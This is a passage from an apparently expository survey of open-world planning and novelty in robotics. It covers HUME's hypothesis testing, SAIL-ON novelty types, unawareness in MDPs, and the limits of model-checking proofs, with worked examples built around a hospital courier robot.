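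The planner weighs the reward for each report against the cost of the actions needed to make it. It may skip a *soft* goal but must achieve a *hard* one. Talamadupula and colleagues ran the robot through a hallway with three rooms, using a green box for an injured person and a blue box for a healthy one. They varied the deadline, the action costs, the reward, and whether reporting was a soft or a hard goal, which made 16 runs. In the eight runs with the shorter deadline, the robot had time to enter only one room, and it did so in six. In the other two, it entered none because reporting was a soft goal with no reward. The experiment shows that the parts of the system work together, but with three rooms and one box for an injured person, it gives little idea of how well the robot would search a real building.

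The placeholders make the planner optimistic. Suppose entering a room subtracts 30 points from a plan's score, finding an injured person adds 100, and only one room in ten contains an injured person. The expected gain from entering is 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20. The planner assumes the person is there, so it calculates a gain of 100 − 30 = 70 and sends the robot in. A rescue commander may want this, but the calculation leaves out the probability of finding anyone.

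An open-world quantified goal also treats a search as complete once the robot has looked. If a desk hides someone from the camera, the closure condition still becomes true, and the planner drops the goal for that room. The designer chooses the object types in advance, so a robot with a goal about humans in zones would find a leaking gas pipe only if somebody had listed it as something to watch for.

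### Assumptions and probabilities

In *Robot Task Planning and Explanation in Open and Uncertain Worlds*, Marc Hanheide and colleagues (2017) made assumptions explicit steps in a robot's plan. A step can either change the robot's beliefs through observation or assume something the robot has not observed. The robot has three layers of knowledge: facts about particular places and things, common sense about what is usual, and diagnostic knowledge about why a task might fail. The upper layers can modify the ones below.

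A courier robot built this way could look for a blanket on a floor it had never visited. Its map shows no linen room, but its common-sense layer includes the rule that hospital floors usually have one, so the planner assumes there is one beyond the mapped part of the corridor and plans a route to it. If the robot reaches the room and can't see a blanket, the diagnostic layer may supply a further assumption, perhaps that the blanket is inside a closed cupboard, which the robot can test by opening it. This is more flexible than a placeholder in each room, since the robot can assume a place as well as the thing in it, and can look for an explanation when the search fails. But it can assume only what the designers' upper layers allow. If they contain nothing about laundry trolleys, the robot will not consider that the blanket might be on one, on its way to be washed.

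*Open-universe probability models* go further by assigning probabilities to how many objects exist. Brian Milch and colleagues introduced BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a language for writing such models, in 2005. A BLOG program can include a *number statement*, which gives a probability distribution for the number of objects of some type. Other statements describe the objects' properties and how those properties lead to observations. In a standard example, someone draws balls from an urn, notes each ball's colour, sometimes wrongly, and puts it back. The task is to infer how many balls the urn holds without knowing whether two blue draws were the same ball. Such models therefore drop the unique-names assumption as well as the closure of objects.

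The courier's corridor makes a small example. Suppose the number of unlisted trolleys in it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, with a mean of 0.5. Before the robot looks,

P(no trolley) = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

so the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent. The camera detects each trolley with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and this time it detects none. For a Poisson distribution, the number of trolleys that the camera missed also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Hence

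P(at least one trolley | none detected) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

One look has reduced the chance of a trolley from 39 per cent to under 10 per cent. A second look that detects nothing reduces it to 2 per cent, provided the two looks fail independently. If a pillar hides the trolley, looking again from the same place adds no information, and the true chance stays above 2 per cent.

XII would have recorded the corridor as completely known after one look, and an open-world quantified goal would have removed its placeholder. The probability model never reaches certainty, and the robot can use the remaining 9.5 per cent to decide whether to slow down or look again. But somebody has to supply the mean of 0.5 and the detection rate of 0.8, and the result is only as accurate as those figures. The number statement also covers only a type that the modeller has declared. It allows for any number of trolleys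 but assigns no probability to a kind of obstacle that the program doesn't mention.

### Asking a language model

Robot designers used to write the common-sense knowledge for these systems by hand. Since about 2022, researchers have tried getting it from language models. COWP, an early example, handles situations in which a robot's usual way of doing a task may not work, such as serving a drink when the cup it needs is unusable. It queries a language model about the task and the robot's skills, and adds the answers to the robot's knowledge of its actions. COWP's designers collected 561 such situations in a dining setting to evaluate it. LASP, published in 2024, queries a language model for the likely cause after an action fails, then adds the missing precondition, object or property to the planner's model.

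In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that methods like these rely too heavily on the language model. They usually treat its additions as correct until an action fails, but a wrong addition doesn't always cause a failure. For example, a robot that has to serve a chicken burger may heat and deliver a fish burger without any execution error. Their system, HUME, therefore treats each addition as a hypothesis and plans how to test it.

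Suppose the courier had an arm, and a nurse asked it to bring a blue blanket to room 3. In HUME's format, two hypotheses might look like this:

| Field | Hypothesis h1 | Hypothesis h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | object existence | object attribute |
| Description | room 2 may contain a blanket | the blanket is blue |
| Content to add | blanket1, located in room 2 | blue(blanket1) |
| Condition | none | h1 |
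| Verification condition | robot in room 2, door open | robot holding blanket1 |

The condition field makes h2 depend on h1, since a blanket that doesn't exist has no colour. Hypotheses of a third type concern the effects of actions, for instance that pressing a certain switch turns on a certain light. HUME works in a loop:

1. A language model translates the instruction into a formal goal.
2. HUME finds the objects and predicates in the goal that its model lacks, and the language model proposes hypotheses to supply them.
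3. A classical planner computes a plan that would achieve the goal if the hypotheses were true. The plan includes *verification actions*, which test the hypotheses.
4. The robot carries out the plan. At each verification action, either its perception software or a model that can interpret images judges the hypothesis.
5. If the hypothesis is true, HUME adds the fact to its model. If it is false, HUME records the failure and goes back to step 2 for another hypothesis.

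For the blanket, the plan is to drive to room 2, verify h1, pick up the blanket, verify h2, drive to room 3 and put the blanket down. If the blanket turns out to be white, the language model's next suggestion might be room 1. The planner tends to verify early because an action on an object with an untested hypothesis carries a penalty of 10 units instead of the usual 1. It plans only for the successful outcome of each test and replans if the test fails. This keeps planning fast, but the planner cannot account for the chance of failure in advance.

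Xiao and colleagues compared a classical planner with a language model that writes plans directly. They tested each with no additions to the model, with hypotheses treated as facts, and with hypotheses treated as uncertain. In one simulation, the robot had to heat, wet or clean blocks using machines whose effects it did not know, half of them unlabeled. In another, it searched five simulated houses, which held 52 objects on average, for items such as a metal kettle or a damask pillow. The versions with no additions consistently failed in the blocks simulation. For both kinds of planner, treating hypotheses as uncertain led to a higher success rate and more efficient routes than treating them as facts.

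In the longer block tasks, HUME had to replan about 38.5 per cent less often than the methods that relied on a language model alone. Each cycle took about as long. HUME spent 7.6 seconds generating hypotheses and 0.25 seconds planning, while a language model took 7.0 seconds to write a plan.

The order of results was similar on a real robot in a home with a kitchen, a living room and a meeting room, though Xiao and colleagues ran each of five tasks only three times. They also repeated failed movements until they worked and fixed the problem by hand if the robot dropped an object. The trials therefore test the planning but give little evidence of how reliably the robot would do housework.

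Two of the demonstrations show why it helps to test the effects of actions. Asked to turn off the living-room light, the robot pressed one of two switches, drove to the living room and found the light still on. It went back and pressed the other. In the other demonstration, a humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It started with the hypothesis that each press of a button added 10 seconds, saw on the display that a press added 5, and revised its plan. A planner that treated either guess as a fact could have reported success with the wrong light off or the wrong time set.

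### What HUME keeps closed

If the language model gives no verification condition for a hypothesis, HUME accepts it as true without testing it. One example in its prompt gives no condition for the claim that a toaster toasts whatever someone puts in it. The tests can also be wrong. In one failure, the robot mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger, and Xiao and colleagues found that the way the gripper held an object could hide the feature the camera needed to see. Some tests are also risky. A robot that goes through an unknown door to see what is behind it might be unable to open it from the other side, and HUME's planner ignores such outcomes.

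The hypotheses are also limited to those the language model proposes, and Xiao and colleagues assume that it will propose the right one within a limited number of attempts. If the only blue blanket is in a staff member's car, the model may never suggest looking there. HUME also assumes that the task is possible, and stops only when it succeeds or reaches its limit on attempts. XII could give up on an impossible file search much sooner because "ls -a" had shown that the file did not exist. A robot in an open world has no observation that rules out every place it hasn't thought of.

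In HUME's formal model, the real world may have objects, predicates and effects that the robot's model lacks, but both have exactly the same set of actions. HUME can therefore learn that a known action, such as pressing a button, has an effect missing from the robot's model, but not that wiping the floor is possible if the robot has no action for wiping.

HUME gets new predicates only from the instruction. "Bring a blue blanket" introduces "blue" if the model doesn't already have it, so HUME can form hypotheses about colour. "Deliver the parcel to room 3" doesn't mention the floor. HUME will look for the parcel if its location is unknown, but it has no reason to query the language model about whether the corridor is wet. The language model could explain why a wet floor matters to a moving robot if it were queried.

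## Novelty inside and outside the agent's vocabulary

A door that shuts by itself and a wet floor both make the courier robot's model inaccurate, but the robot can describe only one of them. *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for research proposals from the US defence research agency DARPA, defines *novelty* as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, their environment or their interactions. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both changes. What an agent can do about a novelty also depends on whether its symbols can express what has changed.

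### A test in the agent's own symbols

A novelty is inside the agent's vocabulary if the agent can express either the assumption that turned out to be false or its opposite, and outside the vocabulary if it can express neither.

The courier robot can record that the door of room 3 is shut today by writing blocked(room3), so this fact is inside its vocabulary. It cannot record that the door tends to close by itself, which is outside its vocabulary, so it will plan the same failed trip tomorrow.

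The wet floor is also outside the robot's vocabulary, because the robot has no symbol for it. Whether the trolley is inside or outside depends on where somebody leaves it. If it is across the corridor, it makes "the corridor is not blocked" false, and the robot can express the opposite. If it is against the wall, it contradicts only the assumption that no objects exist beyond those the robot has names for, which the robot cannot express. A robot with a class of obstacles could give the trolley a new name, as HUME does with "blanket1", and would need no new concept.

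### How the two kinds show themselves

An observation can contradict the model directly when the novelty is inside the agent's vocabulary. For example, if the camera detects a shut door, the program adds only the entry blocked(room3) to its model, and the planner looks for another plan.

When the floor is wet, no single observation contradicts the courier's beliefs. Either its stops become longer for a reason it cannot represent, or its software classifies the situation as something familiar. The second case, *misclassification*, is common in image recognition. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new disease in medical images, which an ordinary classifier assigns to one of its existing disease categories. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) illustrates the first case with a drone in the Amazon whose camera controller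 occasionally short-circuits in the humid air. Software with no symbol for humidity would register only that the camera sometimes fails.

An agent can sometimes absorb an outside novelty by changing a value it already has. Suppose the courier can adjust its braking figure, and water cuts its real braking from 1.5 to 0.9 m/s². Stopping from full speed then takes 1.5²/(2 × 0.9) = 1.25 m instead of 0.75 m. If half its stops are on wet floors, the average braking is 1.2 m/s², which predicts a stop in 0.94 m. The robot would calculate that it can stop within its 1.0 m sensor range, but on a wet floor it would need 25 cm more than that. It could instead use the lowest braking figure it has measured and never exceed 1.34 m/s, which would make it about a tenth slower on dry floors. That limit would be safe until the robot met a more slippery floor. To slow down only on wet floors, the robot would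 have to be able to distinguish them from dry ones.

### New things with familiar features

Some novelties fall between the two kinds. DARPA's announcement mentions programs that recognise when letters have been added to a set of digit images. Such a program can represent an image of the letter A completely, as a grid of pixels, but has no class for it. The courier's camera might likewise detect an object 1.2 m tall, on wheels and moving at walking pace, when its software has classes only for beds, people and trolleys.

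The robot's vocabulary covers all of the object's features, so the robot can use them straight away, for example by keeping its distance from anything 1.2 m tall. But the object fits none of its classes, so the robot lacks the predictions that its model attaches to a class. The model may predict that people give way and beds do not, but the robot has no basis for predicting whether this object will. It can create a class called "unknown type 1", but it can't attach predictions to that class until it has collected examples.

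### Distance from past experience

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) define novelty by comparison with what an agent has already encountered. They distinguish the *world space*, which contains the possible states of the world; the *observation space*, which contains what the sensors and their processing deliver; and the *agent space*, which contains the agent's internal states. A *perceptual operator* maps the world space to the observation space and is the agent's only access to the world.

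Whoever applies the framework must choose a measure D of how dissimilar two states are for the task, and a threshold δ. Let E be the set of world states that the agent has experienced so far. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E

so even the most similar past state must differ from it by more than the threshold. Observation novelty has the same form, with a measure that compares only what the perceptual operator lets through and a threshold of its own. Agent novelty has a different form. It occurs when the agent cannot map an observation to any of its internal states, or maps it to a special state reserved for novel inputs.

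Suppose the courier's past stops from full speed took between 0.72 and 0.78 m, and we set the threshold for observations at 0.10 m. A stop of 1.25 m is novel because it is 0.47 m from the nearest past stop. If a slightly damp floor lengthens a stop to 0.80 m, the difference is only 0.02 m, so the stop is not novel. Setting the threshold too low also causes problems. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, describe underwater vehicle control software that was developed in a simulator where every change in perception meant a real change in state. In the open sea, where the same state produces many different readings, such software constantly reports discrepancies and may never stop replanning. The developers had to group the readings into ranges before the vehicle could do any useful task.

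The three spaces can disagree, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations:

| Name | Definition | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | novel in all three spaces | the floor is wet, the stop is long, and the software flags it |
| Imperceptible | novel in the world but not in the observations | the wheels lock and slide, so a distance counter driven by the wheels misses the skid |
| Ignored | novel in the world or the observations, but not to the agent | the robot measures the long stop and files it as a normal one |
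| Faux | not novel in the world, but novel in the observations or to the agent | a smear on the lens makes a familiar corridor look strange |

Boult and colleagues do not count an observation as agent novelty if the agent maps it to the wrong state, so misclassification is ignored novelty. The shut door can be ignored novelty too. If room 3 has never been shut before, the world is in a new state, but the robot maps what it sees to blocked(room3), which is correct and therefore less harmful than a misclassification. Agent novelty is thus a better sign of the limits of the vocabulary than of broken assumptions.

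Novelty can also be harmless. Boult and colleagues tested this in CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the force of its own push. The researchers built near-optimal controllers for one version of this world and ran them, unaltered, in others. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length made the controllers' predictions worse but did not reduce their performance. A constant sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, because it changes which push is correct. The controllers had a parameter for each of these quantities, so all the changes were inside their vocabulary, but only some were worth adjusting the controllers for.

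A later paper, *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), merges the three spaces into one measurable space with a single dissimilarity measure. The modeller still has to choose a measure that captures the novelty of interest, which is hard when the change is unanticipated. Boult and colleagues advise care in deciding beforehand what matters to a task.

### Changes to the environment

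Other researchers describe what happens to the world and leave the agent's experience out of the definition. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, set the problem of an agent whose expertise is adequate until a sudden, unannounced change. The agent must work out when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore its performance, using little new experience. Langley divides an environment into four parts, each of which can change:

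- the spatio-temporal setting, including quantities that vary from place to place, such as the salinity of water or the grip of a road
- structures, which are the objects and their categories, along with the contents of agents' memories
- processes, such as falling, braking or perceiving
- constraints, which include natural laws as well as the goals and norms of other agents

Each part of Langley's scheme allows changes both inside and outside an agent's vocabulary. When a current reverses direction, the change is a new value for a quantity that an underwater vehicle may already represent, but when fresh water becomes salty, the vehicle may need a new attribute. Similarly, a vehicle that turns more slowly has a new value for an existing parameter, whereas hailstorms are a new process. Langley describes the environment separately from the agent's own model, so the scheme alone isn't enough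 to determine which changes a particular agent can express.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) turns this approach into a formal language based on those that planners use. Its 30 *R-transformations* change how the environment works, while its *T-transformations* change how the environment generates starting situations and scores performance. Some R-transformations introduce symbols, such as ADDTYPE, which adds a kind of object, and ADDFUNCTION, which adds a property or relation. Others, such as CHANGEPROBABILITY, only alter a number.

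In Mudworld, one of their examples, rovers cross a grid where each cell has a 30 per cent chance of being muddy, and mud roughly halves a rover's speed. Raising the chance to 60 per cent would be a T-transformation, and a rover that already represents mud could cope by changing one probability. Adding mud to a world without it would require ADDFUNCTION, and a rover whose model matched the old world would face the same problem as the courier on the wet floor.

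Molineaux and colleagues object to definitions based on experience because, under such definitions, two agents can face the same novelty only if they have identical histories, which makes fair comparison impossible. Boult and colleagues object to the opposite approach because a theory that constructs novelties from a fixed set of transformations is itself a closed world, and so must be incomplete. Both objections seem right. Molineaux and colleagues concede that their language cannot describe changes in what an agent can observe, such as a robot losing its GPS signal. Their approach is better suited to testing agents, where somebody has to create the novelty anyway. Once an agent is at work, the gap between the world and that agent's model is what matters.

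### The eight SAIL-ON types

Researchers in DARPA's programme also sorted novelties by subject matter, so that evaluators could test agents on a range of them. They called the first list provisional and revised it several times. Holder and colleagues give the final eight types, with an example of each from chess. Programs differ in which of these they can express. The last column of the table assumes a program that stores the piece on each of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. Its rules for moving, capturing and winning can be edited, but it has no clock and no record of earlier turns.

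| Type | Chess example | Can the program write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | the board has more columns | no, the new squares have no names |
| Agents | the opponent uses a new opening strategy | yes, as a series of ordinary positions |
| Actions | the opponent takes more time per move | no |
| Relations | rooks and bishops swap starting positions | yes |
| Interactions | capturing a piece also costs the player a piece | yes, as a new effect of capturing |
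| Environment | all pieces move forward one square every three turns | each position, but not the rule |
| Goals | a player must capture one of each type of piece to win | yes, as a condition on the missing pieces |
| Events | captured pieces return after a delay | each position, but not the rule |

Adding a turn counter would bring the environment example wholly inside the vocabulary, and adding a clock would do the same for the opponent's thinking time. The types don't match the distinction between novelty inside and outside the vocabulary, even when the program stays the same. Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type. Their test for objects covers both a new kind of object and a doubling of the starting speed of familiar blocks. They also found that describing the same environment differently can move a novelty from one type to another.

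This may help to explain the programme's finding, reported by Holder and colleagues, that agents able to characterise a novelty did not adapt to it much better. Classifying a novelty as one that concerns "objects" does not determine whether the agent should change a number or invent a concept.

### Actions the agent has yet to discover

Decision theorists study a related problem called *unawareness*. A person is unaware of a possibility if it does not figure in their reasoning at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) applies the idea to actions, which HUME's model treats as a fixed set. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In the paper's version, the agent initially knows only some of the states and actions. It knows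 that it may be missing some, and has an action called "explore" that may reveal a new one.

New states cause little difficulty, because an agent that arrives in one can simply add it. Actions are harder, since the agent cannot try an action it is unaware of. Halpern and colleagues write D(j, t) for the probability that the t-th attempt at exploring succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If one valuable action remains, the chance that the first T attempts all fail is

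(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,T))

When every factor is above zero, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … is infinite. Halpern and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the same sum determines whether any algorithm can learn to act near-optimally, meaning that with high probability its average reward comes close to the best possible. Three discovery rates illustrate the result:

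| D(1, t) | Sum over all attempts | Attempts for a 99.9% chance of discovery | Chance of ever discovering the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | 66 | 100% |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 999 | 100% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | about 0.64 | never reached | 50% |

In the last row, half of all agents will explore forever without finding anything, even if they know that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. Similarly, a mathematician may know how valuable a proof would be without being able to think of it. If the sum is infinite but grows very slowly, learning is possible but can take exponential time. With a high enough discovery rate, it takes polynomial time. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, then succeeds without being told how many states or actions exist.

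It does need to be given D. A constant rate is reasonable if exploring means trying random combinations from a known range of movements, as a robot with many joints might do. For a novelty that nobody anticipated, it is unclear how anyone would estimate the rate. The model also assumes that exploring leaves the state unchanged. That suits a chess player who stops to think, but a courier that experiments with its brakes in a hospital corridor may well change the state.

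### Probabilities after a discovery

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to fit it in with its existing beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do this, because it eliminates possibilities and shares their probability among the rest, and it can never raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the opposite case, in which the set of possibilities grows. The rule takes the same fraction of probability from each old possibility and gives it to the new ones, so the old ones keep their relative odds.

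Suppose the courier gives three outcomes of a delivery the probabilities below, then discovers that it can skid into somebody, and assigns that outcome a probability of 0.2. The other three share the remaining 0.8, so each is multiplied by 0.8:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| not delivered | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| skids into somebody | not in the model | 0.20 |

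On time is still twice as likely as late. If the robot later ruled out skidding, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the first column. The figure of 0.2 has to come from outside the rule.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people's choices before a discovery relate to their choices after it. In their model, each possible state specifies which consequence every available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a new act, such as recording sound, also adds states.

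They treat new links between known acts and known consequences as a separate case, which corresponds closely to novelty inside the vocabulary. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors had words for the bowls and for the disease, but did not conceive that the bowls could help spread the disease. Syphilis, by contrast, was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to America, and nobody could have assigned it any probability beforehand, even zero.

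Proportional shifting is questionable when the discovery is also evidence about the old outcomes. A courier that learns about skidding should probably drive more slowly, which makes "late" more likely relative to "on time", so the two-to-one odds should change. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relaxed the theory so that a discovery can rule out some states that had seemed possible. That covers an extreme case, but many discoveries will change the old odds without ruling out any old outcome.

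### A catch-all called "something else"

A modeller might object that this machinery is unnecessary, because the courier's model could include a fourth outcome from the start, "something else", with a probability of 0.10, and reduce the others to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. When the robot discovers skidding, it moves 0.06 from "something else" to skidding and leaves 0.04. The probabilities always add up to one, the model already covered the new possibility, and unawareness becomes ordinary uncertainty about a vaguely described event. McCarthy's unnamed "something" that may prevent the use of a boat works in much the same way, as does the "unknown" fault state in some diagnosis programs.

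The catch-all makes the agent less confident in its listed outcomes, and it can help with detection. If normal braking predicts a stop of about 0.75 m and the robot takes 1.25 m, "something else" becomes by far the best explanation. But to calculate this, the modeller must say how probable a 1.25 m stop is under "something else", and the label doesn't determine that figure. If the modeller decides that every distance from 0 to 2 m is equally likely, the model gives the next stop a 50 per cent chance of falling within the 1.0 m sensor range. That figure depends entirely on the chosen upper limit, and with a limit of 4 m it would be 25 per cent for the same floor.

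The robot cannot use "something else" to compare its options. "Wet floor" would predict longer stops at higher speeds and normal stops once the floor dries, so it would give the robot a reason to slow down now and speed up later. "Something else" gives it no reason to prefer slowing down to changing route or calling a nurse. A designer can attach a fixed response to "something else", such as stopping and waiting for help, but only if that response is safe whatever the cause, and a robot on a wet floor cannot stop reliably.

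## Why a proof about an agent can fail in a changed world

How well a fixed response to "something else" works depends on how well the designer guessed what might go wrong. A proof about a program can cover every run that the environment model allows, including those nobody thought to test, but it does not cover runs outside that model.

### What a model checker proves

*Model checking* proves a property by having a program explore every state that a system can reach. Let A be the agent, E the environment model and P a property such as "the robot never hits anything". A successful check establishes the guarantee

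A ∥ E ⊨ P

which means that every run of A combined with E satisfies P. If some run violates P, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

The Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) executes the agent's own code and backtracks to try every path, whereas many model checkers examine a simplified description of a program. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF can exhaustively check programs in the BDI language GWENDOLEN. The check runs before the agent starts work, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

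In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check the program of a robot that searches rubble for a buried person. The search area was a grid of nine squares, and the robot could see the person only from the same square. Each time the program read its percepts, the checker tried both "person" and "no person", so E allowed every possible sequence of sightings, including absurd ones. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

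That property concerns only the robot's beliefs. A robot with a broken sensor could satisfy it and still leave someone in the rubble. To prove that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume three things about the world: that the robot sees a person exactly when they share a square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

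### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an *abstract guarantee*, which holds of a model, from an *operational guarantee*, which holds of a physical system where it actually works. An assumption connects the two. If W is the set of behaviours that the real world can produce, the step from model to world is

(A ∥ E ⊨ P) and (W ⊆ E) ⇒ (A ∥ W ⊨ P)

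The model checker establishes the first condition. The second requires E to include everything the world can do. If the world has a behaviour that E lacks, the theorem about E is still true, but it does not apply to a run with that behaviour. Such a run may end safely or in a collision.

Before deploying an agent, developers often cannot tell whether the second condition holds. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that nobody can confirm assumptions about an environment until that environment is fixed.

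### Three routes to failure

**A known event happens in an order that E lacks.** Suppose the courier robot's model allows any room to be blocked at the start of a trip, but not to become blocked during it. A checker can then prove that the robot always reaches room 3 if the room is open when it sets off. But then the door swings shut while the robot is in the corridor. E has runs where the room is open and runs where it is blocked, but none where it changes from one to the other during a trip. The survivor who moves causes the same kind of failure.

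**The agent reads a new event as an old symbol.** A ward starts using a patient hoist, a wheeled frame with a boom that extends past its wheels. The courier's camera classifies it as a bed. In E, no part of a bed extends past its wheels, so a checker can prove that a robot passing half a metre from the wheels won't touch the bed. The courier's program correctly follows the verified plan for a bed, so the courier passes the hoist at that distance and hits the boom.

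*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a partial defence for systems that perceive through neural networks. The method computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the property holds, then monitors the running system for outputs that break that assumption. It would probably miss the hoist, because "bed ahead" is an ordinary output in a hospital.

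**The world enters a state with no counterpart in E.** A wet floor is novelty outside the vocabulary because the courier has no symbol for it. A wet corridor and a dry one therefore correspond to the same state in E, although the robot behaves differently in them.

### The wet floor, worked through

On a dry floor, the courier stops from its full speed of 1.5 m/s in 0.75 m, so "no collision" is provable for any stationary obstacle that the sensor detects at its full range of 1.0 m. Now suppose water halves the braking to 0.75 m/s². The stopping distance doubles to 1.5 m, and the robot reaches the obstacle at a speed of

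√(1.5² − 2 × 0.75 × 1.0) = √0.75 ≈ 0.87 m/s

The robot hits the obstacle with a third of its original kinetic energy. Every symbolic percept was correct, since the robot was in the corridor and there was an obstacle 1.0 m away. The program also gave the command to brake at the right moment.

The assumption that failed here was that the equations of motion approximately describe reality. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) lists the same assumption among those behind its own proofs. The courier's proof allowed for some error in the equations, since the robot could still stop within 1.0 m if its braking deceleration was at least 1.5²/(2 × 1.0) = 1.125 m/s², but water reduced it well below that.

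### Why not let the model allow more?

Engineers often make E more permissive than the world, as Dennis and colleagues did by allowing every sequence of sightings. If P holds for every behaviour in a set, it also holds for any subset that the world produces. The courier's designer could let any door in E open or shut at any time. The checker would then find the run in which room 3 closes during the trip. The designer could add a plan for that case and prove a weaker property, perhaps that the robot either delivers the parcel or reports that it can't.

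Allowing the listed events to occur in any order helps only with failures that depend on their order. The model already allows a bed to appear anywhere at any time, but no bed in it has a boom. Similarly, if every run uses the same braking figure, no order of events produces a stopping distance longer than 0.75 m.

The designer could also replace that figure with a range. If the range includes braking as low as 0.75 m/s², the checker finds the collision, and limiting the robot to about 1.22 m/s restores the proof. But the designer would only think to use a range if somebody had suspected that braking varies. Extending the range to zero would make every speed above zero unsafe.

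A model that allowed anything to happen would include runs in which a bed appears one centimetre ahead or somebody rams the parked robot. Every program would then have at least one run that ended in a collision, so "no collision" could not be proved. Dennis and colleagues could allow every sequence of percepts because their first property concerned only the robot's beliefs. Proofs that cover hidden road users allow any behaviour within stated limits.

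### How likely is the unmodelled?

Every failure happens either when the world has violated E or while E holds. Writing Pr for probability,

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(E violated) + Pr(failure while E holds)

A correct proof about the deployed code reduces the last term to zero but doesn't change Pr(E violated). Suppose the floor is wet on one trip in 500, and the robot has to stop for an obstacle from full speed on one trip in 50. If these are independent and every such stop on a wet floor ends in a collision, the robot collides on one trip in 25,000. The bound gives one in 500 because it counts every violation of E as a failure. To get even this cautious figure, someone has to measure how often the floor is wet, and they can't do the same for a hazard they haven't thought of.

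A log of past events can still give some idea of how often new ones will occur. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Ordinary frequencies are no use, because they share out all the probability among the types already seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next event will be of an unseen type is

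f₁ / n

where n is the number of events in the log and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. If an observer logs 1,000 events on the courier's rounds and 12 types occur once, the estimate is 12/1,000 = 1.2 per cent. To see why, take each event out of the log in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 999. For 12 events it does not. About 1.2 per cent of events were therefore new compared with the rest, and the next event should be new about as often. At that rate, the chance of at least one new type in the next 100 events is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent.

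*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate as about 0.61/n. For 1,000 events, that is a typical error of √0.00061, or 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The worst case occurs when types seen once make up a large share of the log, so the error for the courier is probably much smaller.

The method assumes that past and future events are independent draws from the same distribution. If the hospital changes its floor polish next week, last month's log will not reliably predict later events. The method also assumes that someone has decided what counts as a type of event. If the observer files every stop under "stopped for obstacle", a skid on a wet floor does not increase f₁. The estimate also does not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones, and most new types of event in a hospital corridor are probably harmless.

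The choice of types can largely determine the result. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the idea from unseen types to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They sorted 1,533 recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78 types. The share of probability in types with too few examples rose as the types became finer. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability was in types with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the agreement as evidence that the method is general. This evidence is weak, because dividing a small sample more finely can raise the figure. Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give types absent from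 the sample a probability of zero.

### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers have to decide when the risk from unlisted situations is low enough to sell a vehicle. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually called ISO 21448, deals with hazards in vehicles that have no electrical or electronic fault. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published this first edition in June 2022. It is still current, although ISO began studying a working draft for its replacement on 3 July 2026.

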